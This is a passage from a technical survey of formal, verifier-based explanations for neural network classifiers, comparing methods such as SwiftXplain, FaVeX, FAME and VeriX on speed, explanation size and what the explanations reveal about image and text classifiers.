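SwiftXplain's advantage was clearer on the two convolutional networks where the other methods failed. To test 1,024 pixels in four hours, deletion would have to complete a query every 14 seconds. SwiftXplain needed 45 rounds of parallel queries, at about 96 seconds each. The comparison slightly understates deletion's performance, because a run that stops early still has a valid weak AXp. It also does not show whether the extra cores would help more inside the verifier, which the prototype limited to one core per query.

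The number of queries does not reliably predict running time. On the small dense digit network, dichotomic search took about half as long as deletion, even though it sent 1,104 queries and deletion sent 784. Its average query was much faster.

Times from different papers are even harder to compare. VeriX averaged 175 seconds per digit, and deletion took 151 seconds here on the dense network. The two experiments used different networks, radii, verifiers and computers, so these times can't show which program is better.

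### Contrastive explanations that fill most of an image

Izza and Marques-Silva ran a similar comparison for CXps, again with 60 cores for the parallel method, SwiftCXp, and two for dichotomic search. Both methods start from the pixels changed by the first adversarial example.

| Network | ε | Pixels changed at the start | Average CXp | Dichotomic search | SwiftCXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small dense | 0.08 | 49% | 66 pixels | 386 queries, 75 s | 97 rounds, 91 s |
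| Digits, dense | 0.08 | 59% | 186 pixels | 1,235 queries, 611 s | 198 rounds, 588 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 72% | 572 pixels | none finished | 48 rounds, 933 s |
| Signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 99% | 130 pixels | none finished | 61 rounds, 18 s |
| Signs, dense | 0.15 | 99% | 216 pixels | none finished | 34 rounds, 68 s |

On the dense digit network, SwiftCXp replaced 1,235 queries with 198 rounds, but the average time fell only from 611 to 588 seconds. A round took 6.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 seconds for a single query.

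These averages make SwiftCXp look worse than it was. Dichotomic search did not finish on 20% of the images for this network, and its average must exclude them, since the longest run it includes took 633 seconds and the time limit was four hours. Counting each failure as four hours would raise the average to about 3,370 seconds. On the small dense network, where 35% of the runs failed, doing the same would raise the average from 75 to about 5,090 seconds. SwiftCXp finished on every image, so its main benefit was on the difficult ones.

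The most surprising result is that the average CXp on the convolutional digit network contained 572 pixels, or 73% of the image. The first adversarial example had changed about 72% of the pixels. The remaining queries therefore removed almost none of them, and most of the 933 seconds went into proving that nearly all were needed.

The ℓ∞ formula for linear classifiers shows how this can happen. Let ε* be the distance to the nearest input of another class, which is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The features in a CXp must have at least a fraction ε*/ε of the total absolute weight. If ε equals ε*, every feature with a non-zero weight has to change, so the CXp contains them all. If ε is twice ε*, features with half of the total are enough.

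If the network were linear and all 784 pixels had equal weight, a CXp of 572 pixels would mean that ε was only about 1.37 times ε*, the distance to the nearest change of class. With ε = 0.15, that distance would be about 0.11. Real networks don't meet these conditions, but the example shows that a large CXp may mostly reflect a radius chosen just above the distance at which the class first changes. An AXp in the same example would have 213 pixels, because fixing that many leaves only 571 free, one too few to change the class.

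The CXp may also be much larger than the smallest one. It can consist of many weak pixels that are all needed to change the class, even if a few stronger pixels could change it on their own.

Izza and Marques-Silva also measured how long it takes to list up to 100 CXps for an image. The average was 253 seconds on the small convolutional sign network and 7,133 seconds, or about two hours, on the dense digit network. In one traffic-sign example, the CXps averaged 59 pixels each but covered only 160 different pixels in total, so they overlapped heavily. Because the program stopped at 100 CXps, a pixel that appeared in none of them could still belong to one the program had not found.

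## Experiments on large networks, where verifiers often give up

On networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs, a verifier often reaches its time limit without finding a proof or an adversarial example. If a program keeps every undecided pixel fixed, its explanation is correct but covers much of the image. Recent methods are designed to get more information from a verifier that can't answer every query.

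### Why branch and bound runs out of time

Branch and bound computes a lower bound on the gap between the score for class c and the highest other score, and splits the problem if that bound isn't positive. Suppose an input x can vary between −1 and 1, and the gap is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each ReLU can reach 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a lower bound of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out a change of class. If it splits on the sign of x, only one ReLU is active in each half, so the gap is at least 0.5 in both and the class can't change.

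One split was enough because it settled both units. In a large network, thousands of units may be able to take either sign, and a split may settle only one. If the verifier has to try every combination of signs for 30 units, it has to solve 2^30 subproblems, or about a billion. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban solved up to 2,000 subproblems at once on a graphics processor, but at that rate a billion would still take more than 500,000 batches.

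The difficulty of verification also depends on how the network is built. Ladner and colleagues describe ReLUSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that more of its units can take either sign, without changing its outputs. A verifier may therefore time out on one network and succeed on another that makes the same decisions.

Deletion makes timeouts especially likely. It keeps freeing pixels as long as the verifier can prove that the class won't change, so most of its later queries have slightly more free pixels than the verifier can handle.

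### What verifiers could decide in 2026

In the 2026 verification competition, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. But 1,080 of the problems involved networks with only about 4,000 parameters. The results on larger image classifiers give a better idea of what explanation programs can expect:

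| Problems | Largest network | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3.8 million parameters | 80% of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million parameters | 89% of 200 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet photographs | 138 million parameters | all 18 |

The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems had removed images that a simple method could verify. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel vary, and even a very large network can be manageable with so few free features, so the VGG16 result is less surprising than it looks.

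Another set of problems came from networks that had certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier gave no answer for 5% of the images overall, ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% by network. On 60 problems that Kaulen selected to include many slow or unsolved cases, the best tool in the competition solved 63%.

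These tests use one query per image, while deletion uses one per pixel. At a failure rate of 1.3%, an image of 1,024 pixels would have about 13 undecided pixels. In practice there are far more, because deletion's queries are harder than typical robustness tests.

### Leaving undecided pixels free

Suppose an image has 100 pixels. Each free pixel can lower the score by 1, and the class changes when the score falls by 60. The verifier proves robustness when at most 30 pixels are free, finds an adversarial example when at least 60 are free, and times out in between.

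Standard deletion frees the first 30 pixels. Every later query has 31 free pixels and times out, so the explanation includes all 70 remaining pixels. The program never finds an adversarial example because it never frees enough pixels for one to exist. An AXp needs only 41 pixels, since fixing 41 leaves 59 free, too few for an adversarial example to exist.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban instead leave a feature free when its query times out. In this example, the next 29 queries also time out, but those pixels stay free. Each query after that has 60 free pixels and finds an adversarial example. The program has now divided the pixels into three groups:

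- 30 invariants, which the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the class;
- 29 unknowns, on which the verifier timed out;
- 41 counterfactuals, each of which gave an adversarial example when the program freed it along with the invariants and unknowns.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban call the counterfactuals and unknowns together a verifier-optimal robust explanation. A complete verifier leaves no unknowns, and the explanation is then an ordinary AXp.

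Fixing all 70 counterfactuals and unknowns guarantees the class, so they form a weak AXp. Fixing only the counterfactuals doesn't guarantee it, because the verifier hasn't shown that the unknowns and invariants can vary together without changing the class. If they can, the counterfactuals are an AXp, as they are in this example.

The 41 counterfactual pixels are not a CXp, because freeing them alone lowers the score by at most 41, which isn't enough to change the class. For each counterfactual pixel, the program has shown only that freeing it together with the unknowns and invariants can change the class, so together they form a weak CXp. This set contains a CXp, which may leave out the counterfactual pixel but must then include at least one unknown, because the invariants can't change the class by themselves.

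### An example with nine features

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban illustrate the difference with a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. They test the features in order, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6. Both methods find that features 1 to 5 are invariant and that freeing feature 6 as well allows an adversarial example. The query for feature 7 then times out.

The standard method fixes feature 7, proves that feature 8 is invariant, and times out on feature 9, which gives the explanation {6,7,9}. The new method leaves feature 7 free and finds adversarial examples for features 8 and 9. Its counterfactuals are features 6, 8 and 9, and its only unknown is feature 7.

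The two runs together don't support their description of the counterfactuals as more important to the decision than the unknown features. The standard run proved that the class can't change when only features 1 to 5 and 8 vary. So the adversarial example for feature 8 must change feature 7, the only other free feature, and may not need to change feature 8 at all.

The example also contradicts the definition it is meant to illustrate. An explanation is verifier-optimal only if the verifier can't prove robustness when any other feature is added to the invariants. Here the verifier had already proved robustness with feature 8 added, and {6,7,9} is a smaller explanation with the same guarantee. The theorem that the algorithm always satisfies the definition is therefore false. The mistake doesn't affect the guarantee that fixing the counterfactuals and unknowns preserves the class.

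### Reusing work between queries

The FaVeX algorithm can compute both kinds of explanation. It switches from binary search to one-by-one testing, as described earlier, and saves work in two other ways because consecutive queries usually differ by only one free feature.

One technique FaVeX uses is to reuse branches from earlier queries. In the nine-feature example, the verifier splits on the sign of one unit's input and then, in one half, on the sign of another's. This gives three cases that together cover every possibility. When the next query frees feature 9 as well, the verifier starts from these three cases instead of the whole problem. It must still compute new bounds for each case, but it doesn't need to find useful splits again. FaVeX discards the stored cases when there are too many.

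The other is a restricted attack, which starts from the point where the previous search for an adversarial example came closest to changing the class. FaVeX varies only the newly freed feature, trying 128 starting values in parallel. If this attack fails, the verifier still has to look for a proof.

The table gives average results for standard explanations of 100 images on small dense networks. Every method used the same verifier, so the times are comparable.

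| Images and network | Explanation | One feature at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20 ReLUs | 71 pixels | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| Traffic signs, 20 ReLUs | 352 pixels | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| Digits, 100 ReLUs | 83 pixels | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| Traffic signs, 100 ReLUs | 287 pixels | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 100 ReLUs | 204 pixels | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

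For traffic signs on the larger network, reusing branches reduced the time for binary search from 477 to 275 seconds. Adding the restricted attack reduced it to 55 seconds, and switching to one feature at a time, to 30.

FaVeX also ranks each feature by a lower bound on the gap between the scores for class c and its closest rival, whereas Wu and colleagues' method uses a lower bound on the score for class c alone. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, this order reduced the average explanation from 223 pixels to 204, but on digits the older order gave smaller explanations.

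### Networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban then tested two convolutional networks that had undergone certified training. CNN-3 has three layers and about 25,000 ReLUs. CNN-7 has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. Each query had a limit of 60 seconds. These are averages over ten images for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7:

| Network and images | ε | Standard method | Verifier-optimal method |
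|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 0.25 | 248 pixels, 45 min | 160 counterfactuals and 94 unknowns, 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 pixels, 2.5 h | 210 counterfactuals and 252 unknowns, 19 min |
| CNN-7, digits | 0.25 | 452 pixels, 4 h | 207 counterfactuals and 249 unknowns, 74 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 pixels, 7 h | 467 counterfactuals and 266 unknowns, 1.8 h |

The standard method found no adversarial examples on either network, so every pixel in its explanations was there because the verifier had failed to give an answer, as in the 100-pixel example. The verifier-optimal method was three to eight times as fast, because a query ends as soon as the program finds an adversarial example, but its explanations were up to 3% larger.

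The choice of radius partly explains the number of timeouts. The CIFAR-10 version of CNN-7 had been trained to resist changes of up to 2/255, an eighth of the radius used for its explanations. A non-empty explanation requires a radius at which the network isn't robust, and proofs are harder at larger radii.

Some of the time-saving methods stopped working at this scale. For digits on CNN-7, binary search took longer than testing one pixel at a time (9,165 seconds versus 7,980) because the explanations were so large. Reusing branches reduced the time by only 49 seconds. The restricted attack still helped with digits, increasing the average number of counterfactuals from 151 to 196, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it increased the average by only one.

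The division into counterfactuals and unknowns also depends on how the program runs. When FaVeX tested the CIFAR-10 pixels in a different order on CNN-7, the average number of counterfactuals rose from 467 to 513, while the total size of the explanation barely changed. A longer time limit or a faster processor could also move pixels between the groups. "Unknown" therefore means that one verifier couldn't settle the pixel in the time allowed, which isn't evidence that the pixel matters less.

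### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

FAME, the method that Boumazouza and colleagues developed, uses quick, approximate bounds to free many features together. For each other class i, a program computes a linear function that is never below the score for i minus the score for c within the permitted region. Let b_i be the value of this function at v, and let c_ij be the most that feature j can add to it. Then all the features in a set A can vary together without another class overtaking c if

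b_i + Σ c_ij ≤ 0 for every class i other than c,

where the sum covers the features in A. This is like the earlier test for linear classifiers under ℓ∞, except that the linear function is only a bound on the network. A set that fails the test may still be safe to free.

The aim is to free as many features as possible. Each class other than the predicted one has a budget of −b_i, and each freed feature uses up part of every budget. Finding the largest set of features to free is NP-hard with more than two classes, so FAME uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it computes the largest share of any one budget that freeing the feature would use, then frees the features with the smallest values first.

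In one of their examples, two other classes have budgets of 10 and 20, and three features have these costs:

| Feature | Cost to the budget of 10 | Cost to the budget of 20 | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, so FAME keeps it fixed.

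If every pixel can vary at once, the bounds are often too loose to free any pixels. FAME therefore computes bounds for changes to at most m pixels, and tries different values of m. After freeing a group, it computes new bounds that allow those pixels and up to m others to vary, which often lets it free more. The published pseudocode has a small error that lets it free m + 1 pixels when the bounds cover only m.

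Finally, FAME tests the remaining pixels one at a time. The result is a weak AXp: no single pixel can be removed from it using the same bounds, though an exact verifier might be able to remove more. To get a true AXp, Boumazouza and colleagues then run the attacks and exact verification described earlier, with Marabou as the verifier.

They compared FAME with Wu and colleagues' method on four small networks, using a radius of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs:

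| Network | Wu and colleagues' method | FAME alone | FAME, then exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Signs, dense | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

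FAME alone was faster on every network and gave smaller explanations on three of the four. An approximate method can give smaller explanations than an exact one here because the size of Wu and colleagues' explanations depends on the pixel order.

For the dense sign network, the average explanation had 243 pixels after a single round of freeing pixels, but 333 after repeated rounds. Later rounds can only free more pixels, so the two averages can't come from running the same procedure on the same images.

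Boumazouza and colleagues also tested ResNet-2B, a network with several thousand ReLUs that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, at a radius of 2/255. The exact method ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. They report 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which conflicts with the 476 because the final stage can only free more pixels. The average explanation therefore had about 548 pixels or about 783, depending on which figure is correct.

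### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, make each query easier by shrinking the network. Their program merges units that behave similarly over the permitted inputs and tracks the error this introduces. For example, suppose two units always output between 0.97 and 1, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and 3 and adds the results. The program can replace both with a single contribution between 4.85 and 5.

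The reduced network gives a range of possible scores for each class instead of one number. A set of fixed features passes the test if the lowest score for the predicted class c is at least as high as the highest score for any other class. The ranges always contain the original network's scores, so a set that passes is also sufficient for the original network. In one small example, fixing two of three features keeps the score for the predicted class between 46 and 55 and the other score between 15 and 22.

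A set that fails on the reduced network may still be sufficient for the original, because the merging may have made the ranges too wide. The program then restores some of the merged units and tries to remove more features from the explanation. The explanation shrinks as the network grows. Every version is a weak AXp for the original network, so the user can stop at any time. If the process continues to the full network and the verifier is complete, the result is an AXp.

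Bassan and colleagues report that their method was much faster than earlier verification-based methods and gave much smaller explanations. Much of the speedup comes from the early stages, because a small fraction of the network can be enough to rule out most unneeded pixels. Like FAME, the method can prove that pixels are unnecessary without an exact analysis of the full network. Proving that a pixel is necessary still requires an adversarial example on the original network.

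### Comparing the methods

All these methods can produce weak AXps, but they provide different evidence about the pixels in them. FAME's bounds show which pixels can be free, but provide no evidence that any remaining pixel is needed. The verifier-optimal method gives an adversarial example for each counterfactual pixel, although that example may depend on the unknowns.

The published times don't show which method is fastest. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban used their own verifier when they reimplemented Wu and colleagues' binary search, so their comparison measures the effect of the explanation algorithm. Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME's quick bounds with searches that used Marabou, so their speed-up also reflects the change of verifier.

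Explanation sizes are also hard to compare. Both teams tested digit networks with two hidden layers of ten units. FaVeX's explanations averaged 71 pixels at a radius of 0.1, and FAME's averaged 225 at a radius of 0.05. For a single network, the smallest AXp can't shrink as the radius grows, so the larger radius doesn't explain why FaVeX's explanations were smaller. The teams also trained their networks differently, and Boumazouza and colleagues left out images on which the network was robust.

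### Transformers and the present size limit

FaVeX works on networks built from ReLUs, but most large language models are transformers, which use other nonlinear operations that are harder to bound. The 2026 competition included two small transformers that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. The problems used a radius of 1/255 and excluded images that were easy to verify or attack. The competition's totals imply that α,β-CROWN proved robustness for at least 117 of the 200 images.

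Other researchers are adapting verification to this kind of network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies abstraction refinement to transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next word or word fragment when its internal representation of the input changes slightly.

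The GPT-2 method relies on a safety multiplier, whose value the researchers checked by sampling. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at a radius of 0.002, but sampling showed that some certificates were wrong. With a multiplier of 2, it certified 40%, and sampling found no errors, which supports the certificates but doesn't prove them correct. The method certifies predictions but doesn't find which input features are sufficient for them.

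The largest network explained in these experiments is CNN-7, with 17 million parameters and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. GPT-2, released in 2019, has about seven times as many parameters, and the largest language models now have a trillion or more, roughly 60,000 times as many. Certified training had made CNN-7 easier to verify, but one explanation still took more than an hour and left about 250 pixels undecided.

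## Experiments and case studies on what the explanations reveal

Computing an explanation takes many robustness queries, so it should reveal something that a single query or the network's confidence does not. Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks, and almost all of it concerns the networks rather than the people who would read the explanations.

### Larger explanations for wrong predictions

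Low confidence is the usual warning sign that a network has made a mistake. Many networks convert their class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the confidence. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using confidence to detect both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. But networks are often confident when they are wrong, so in 2024 Wu and colleagues tested the number of pixels in an abductive explanation (AXp) as another signal.

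Wrong predictions had much larger explanations. On a dense network that classified digits, with each pixel free to change by up to 5% of its range, AXps averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones.

To test whether they could detect mistakes from size, they collected 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for handwritten digits, and the same numbers for traffic signs. They describe size as competitive with confidence on both datasets, but don't say it is better. They trained a program to detect mistakes from size and confidence together, using 700 images from each dataset, and tested it on the other 300. It was right for 82% of the digits and 73% of the signs, where guessing would give 50%. Other kinds of detector did about as well. All the detectors used both signals, so their accuracy doesn't show how much size added.

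Half of the test images were misclassified, whereas the dense digit network misclassifies only about 6% of images in normal use. At that error rate, a detector that recognised 82% of mistakes and 82% of correct predictions would be right in only about 23% of its warnings.

Explanation size did better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave a convolutional digit-recognition network 300 digits, 300 photographs of objects and animals, and 300 traffic signs, all in greyscale and at the same image size. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 93% of the time, and a randomly chosen sign did 98% of the time. Confidence did worse on both.

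This is the best evidence that an explanation's size contains information that confidence lacks, but the test was probably easy. The digits are white strokes on a black background, while photographs are full of greys, so counting grey pixels might have worked as well. Computing confidence also takes only one run of the network, while computing an explanation for this network took about 40 seconds.

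### What size can add to the margin

For a linear classifier, the weights are the same for every input, so under ℓ∞ with a fixed radius, the size of the smallest AXp depends only on the score. The size therefore gives no information beyond the score, and the exact score can't be recovered from it. In the four-feature classifier at ε = 1, the smallest AXp is empty for scores above 10. It has one feature for scores above 6 and up to 10, two for scores above 3 and up to 6, three for scores above 1 and up to 3, and four for positive scores up to 1.

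When a neural network is sensitive to different features at different inputs, the size of the smallest AXp can distinguish inputs that have the same margin and the same distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose a network with four features is approximately linear around each of two inputs, with a margin of 5 at both. The weights are 10, 0, 0 and 0 around the first input and all 2.5 around the second. For both inputs, the nearest adversarial example is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5. At ε = 1, however, the smallest AXp has one feature for the first input and three for the second.

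Size therefore also reflects how widely a network's sensitivity is spread over the features. Whether this spread helps to predict mistakes is an open question. Wu and colleagues compared size only with confidence. Answering the question would require comparing size with the distance to the nearest change of class on the same images.

Their comparison of two training methods suggests that size and robustness overlap a good deal. They trained one digit network normally and another partly on adversarial examples, then explained 300 predictions of each kind. The attacked images came from attacks on a third network.

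| Images and predictions | Normal training: robust images, average AXp of the rest | Adversarial training: robust images, average AXp of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct | 4%, 177 pixels | 52.3%, 128 pixels |
| Ordinary, wrong | 0.3%, 399 pixels | 2%, 311 pixels |
| Attacked, correct | 0%, 466 pixels | 6.7%, 299 pixels |
| Attacked, wrong | 0%, 562 pixels | 0.3%, 536 pixels |

Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training taught the network which pixels matter. A simpler account is that the network became less sensitive to small changes, so more pixels could vary freely before the class changed. The averages also understate the difference because they leave out robust images, whose explanations are empty. If those images are counted as zero pixels, the average for correct predictions on ordinary images falls from 170 to 61.

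The table also shows a problem with using explanation size to detect mistakes. With normal training, explanations were larger on average for correctly classified attacked images than for misclassified ordinary images. A large explanation may therefore mean that the image is unusual, even though the prediction is right.

### Pixels that rule out other classes

Deletion produces an adversarial example for every pixel that it keeps in an explanation, provided the verifier reaches a result. In *VeriX*, Wu and colleagues used these examples to see which other classes each pixel helped to rule out. For a handwritten 1, they coloured each pixel by whether the network classified its adversarial example as 8, 5 or 2. Many of the pixels in their digit explanations were in the black background, because white strokes there could have changed the network's prediction to another digit.

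Explanation programs that select the most prominent parts of an image can miss this. Anchors, for example, divides an image into segments and keeps those that seem sufficient for the network to predict the class. When Wu and colleagues kept the segments chosen for a "keep right" sign and replaced the background, the network classified the result as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. In another photograph of the sign, strong light in the background distorted the segments, and the explanation included an area outside the sign.

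The colours make the class attached to each pixel look more definite than it is. The adversarial example for a pixel can also change every pixel freed before it, and the verifier returns only one of possibly many examples. Processing the pixels in a different order could give the same pixel a different class.

Wu and colleagues also found that digit explanations were scattered over the background, while traffic-sign explanations stayed mostly inside the sign. The digit network was dense and the sign network was convolutional, so the difference could come from either the images or the type of network.

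### The taxiing aircraft

The most practical case in *VeriX* is a system that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, which the system crops and shrinks to a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels. A network then estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a controller uses the estimate to correct the aircraft's position. In the six examples in the paper, the estimates were within 0.2 metres of the true distance.

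The explanations included the painted lines, especially the centreline, and some plain ground at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to take account of where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. This is plausible, and an engineer might not have expected it.

Their conclusion about safety does not follow. They used a radius of 5% and say this suggests that modest changes, such as weather-related changes in brightness, will not compromise taxiing. But the guarantee holds only if every pixel in the explanation keeps its exact value, and a change in brightness would alter those pixels too. If the verifier answered every query, a non-empty AXp proves that some change of at most 5% per pixel moves the estimate outside the permitted range. That change may not look like a change in the weather, but the explanation doesn't rule out that it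 could.

### Words and their neighbours

For text, La Malfa and colleagues mostly limited changes to a box instead of an ε-ball. For each word, they found the k words with the closest embeddings and took the smallest box containing those embeddings. If each embedding had two numbers, and the neighbours were at (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1), the box would contain every point with both numbers between 0 and 2. An explanation then guarantees the class even if each word outside the explanation changes to one of its k neighbours.

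The box also contains points that aren't the embedding of any word. In this example, (2,2) could be one. An explanation may include some words just to rule out these points, as with other impossible inputs.

They explained why small networks, with at most 20,000 parameters, classified film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. They selected 40 texts from each of three datasets, deliberately including difficult ones, such as those with double negatives.

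La Malfa and colleagues used explanations to look for bias. They call a decision biased if the class can change when only protected words change, meaning words that should not affect the decision, such as actors' names. In this report's terms, the protected words then form a weak contrastive explanation (CXp), and by duality every AXp contains at least one of them. The researchers check for bias by searching for an explanation that leaves out all the protected words. A single robustness query in which only those words can change would give the same answer.

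La Malfa and colleagues found that every explanation had to include at least one proper name for a review of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* and for a review naming Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor. For the second review, the boxes covered 375 neighbours for each word, so the permitted changes were large. Both results came from a network that took only ten words as input and was 80% accurate. They show that a prediction can depend on proper names, but La Malfa and colleagues did not count how often this happens.

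The duality also matters for a suggestion in *VeriX* that finding skin tone in an explanation could reveal bias in a program for diagnosing skin disease. A single AXp could omit skin tone even though another contains it, just as {1,2} omits features 3 and 4 in the four-feature classifier at ε = 1. If skin tone appears in only some of the AXps, changing it alone cannot change the diagnosis, although changing it together with other features can.

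Explanations can also help find the cause of a mistake. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. La Malfa and colleagues concluded from the explanation that the network had treated "not" as a sign of a negative review instead of a reversal of "dreadful". The proof shows only that the words in the explanation were sufficient for the negative classification. How the network used them is the researchers' interpretation, which they could test by changing the wording.

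### High precision without a guarantee

La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether the explanations from Anchors held throughout the boxes. Anchors searches for explanations with high precision, the probability that the class stays the same when a language model rewrites the rest of the text.

| Network and texts | Average precision of Anchors | Explanations that held throughout the boxes |
|---|---|---|
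| Dense, film reviews | 99.6% | 12.5% |
| Dense, tweets | 97.5% | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 99.5% | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 97.1% | 5.4% |

The two columns are compatible, because one bad replacement in a thousand hardly affects precision but breaks a guarantee. Some of the failures may also come from points in the boxes that match no word, which Anchors would never have tried. High precision therefore does not guarantee that the class stays the same, but the comparison probably overstates how often real rewording would change it.

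La Malfa and colleagues can repair explanations from Anchors by adding the fewest words needed to make them hold. This keeps most of the original explanation, but the result may be longer than the shortest explanation that holds.

### Attacks that change few words

La Malfa and colleagues' hitting-set search for the shortest explanation often failed to finish when the permitted changes were large, so they added attacks designed to change as few words as possible. The explanation must include at least one of the words changed in each adversarial example, so an example that changes two words narrows the choice much more than one that changes ten.

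Five short texts, tested with a two-hour limit, illustrate the effect. The last column is for a different algorithm, which searches directly for the largest set of words that can be free.

| Text | Hitting sets alone | With attacks on few words | Search for the largest free set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 88 s | 9 s | 48 s |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful…" | 115 s | 10 s | 0.4 s |
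| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | unfinished | 79 s | 0.8 s |
| A tweet about a day of chores | unfinished | 1,521 s | 0.4 s |
| A tweet asking for a reply | unfinished | 159 s | 931 s |

On three texts, the algorithm found an answer only with the attacks. The other algorithm was still faster on three of the five texts, so neither is best for every text. La Malfa and colleagues chose these texts to show the benefit of the attacks, so the table does not give a typical speed-up.

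### Decisions over several steps

A robot's neural network makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects what the robot encounters next. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends both AXps and CXps to such sequences. An AXp for k steps is a choice of features at each step that, when fixed, guarantees the whole sequence of actions. The guarantee holds whatever values the other features take, as long as each state could follow from the one before. A CXp is a choice of features whose change can alter at least one action. Neither definition limits how far the inputs can be from the original ones.

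In one example, a network with three yes-or-no features chooses the same action at (1,1,1) and then at (1,0,1). Feature 3 never changes from one step to the next, and its value of 1 is enough to guarantee the action. Fixing feature 3 at the first step therefore explains both decisions.

Explaining the two steps separately would give feature 3 twice, although once is enough. The only CXp contains feature 3 at both steps, because the feature cannot change at one step without changing at the other. The minimal hitting sets of this CXp are feature 3 at the first step and feature 3 at the second, so the duality holds here too.

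The direct way to compute such an explanation is to join k copies of the network and explain them as one large network, but this can make each query exponentially harder. Bassan and colleagues avoid much of this work by going through the steps in order. While they test features at step i, they keep all features of later steps fixed. If any action then changes, the action at step i must change, so the query needs only the first i copies.

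The study tested its methods on navigation in a two-dimensional grid and on a robot navigation system. It reports that they were faster and gave smaller explanations than earlier formal methods, and that their results were more precise than those of heuristic explanation programs. Their main contribution to understanding a network is identifying information from an early step that determines later actions, which an explanation of a single decision cannot show.

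### Resistance to one dangerous class

Wang and colleagues' 2026 method for named classes looks for changes that provably do not produce the named class. It ranks pixels by sensitivity, then uses binary search to find how many from the top of the ranking can vary together before the proof fails. In the four-feature classifier at ε = 1, with class 0 as the named class, it would return {1}, because varying features 1 and 2 together can change the class.

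The experiments compared the method with VeriX and with versions of LIME and Anchors adapted to the task. Fidelity was measured by how much the named class's score rose relative to the original class's score after a worst-case change to the selected pixels within ε, with a penalty if other classes overtook the named one.

| Method | Digits: fidelity, pixels, time | Signs: fidelity, pixels, time |
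|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.56, 121, 12 s | 0.78, 31, 47 s |
| VeriX | 0.16, 472, 700 s | 0.10, 765, 1,536 s |
| LIME, adapted | 0.09, 44, 3 s | 0.32, 47, 5 s |
| Anchors, adapted | 0.11, 42, 4 s | 0.57, 75, 9 s |

Wang and colleagues count fewer pixels as better for every method. This makes sense for VeriX, which returns pixels to hold fixed, because a small set means that little is needed to guarantee the class. But their own method returns pixels that may vary, so a small set means that the proof covers few changes. They themselves note that a robust network gives a large set and a fragile one may give an empty set.

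In the paper's comparison of verifiers on a smaller digit network, an exact verifier certified sets of 130 pixels on average, and an approximate one certified sets of 111. The approximate verifier's sets are smaller because it proved less, though the paper suggests that they are more critical.

The fidelity score also favours their method, which selects pixels by their effect on the named class, while VeriX does not take that class as an input. Their method is faster because it uses binary search to find one cut-off point in a list of 784 pixels, which takes about ten queries, while VeriX tests the pixels one at a time.

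The pictures look sensible. For a "straight ahead" sign, the selected pixels were on the side of the arrow where the head of a left or right arrow would be. The pictures are evidence that the ranking works, because the ranking had already determined which pixels came first and the proof only determined how many to show.

### Scores computed from lists of explanations

Researchers can also use a full list of explanations to score each feature. The simplest score is the share of AXps that contain the feature, called formal feature attribution. Another is the Shapley value, from game theory. If the features are fixed one at a time in random order, a feature's Shapley value is the probability that fixing it is the step that first guarantees the class.

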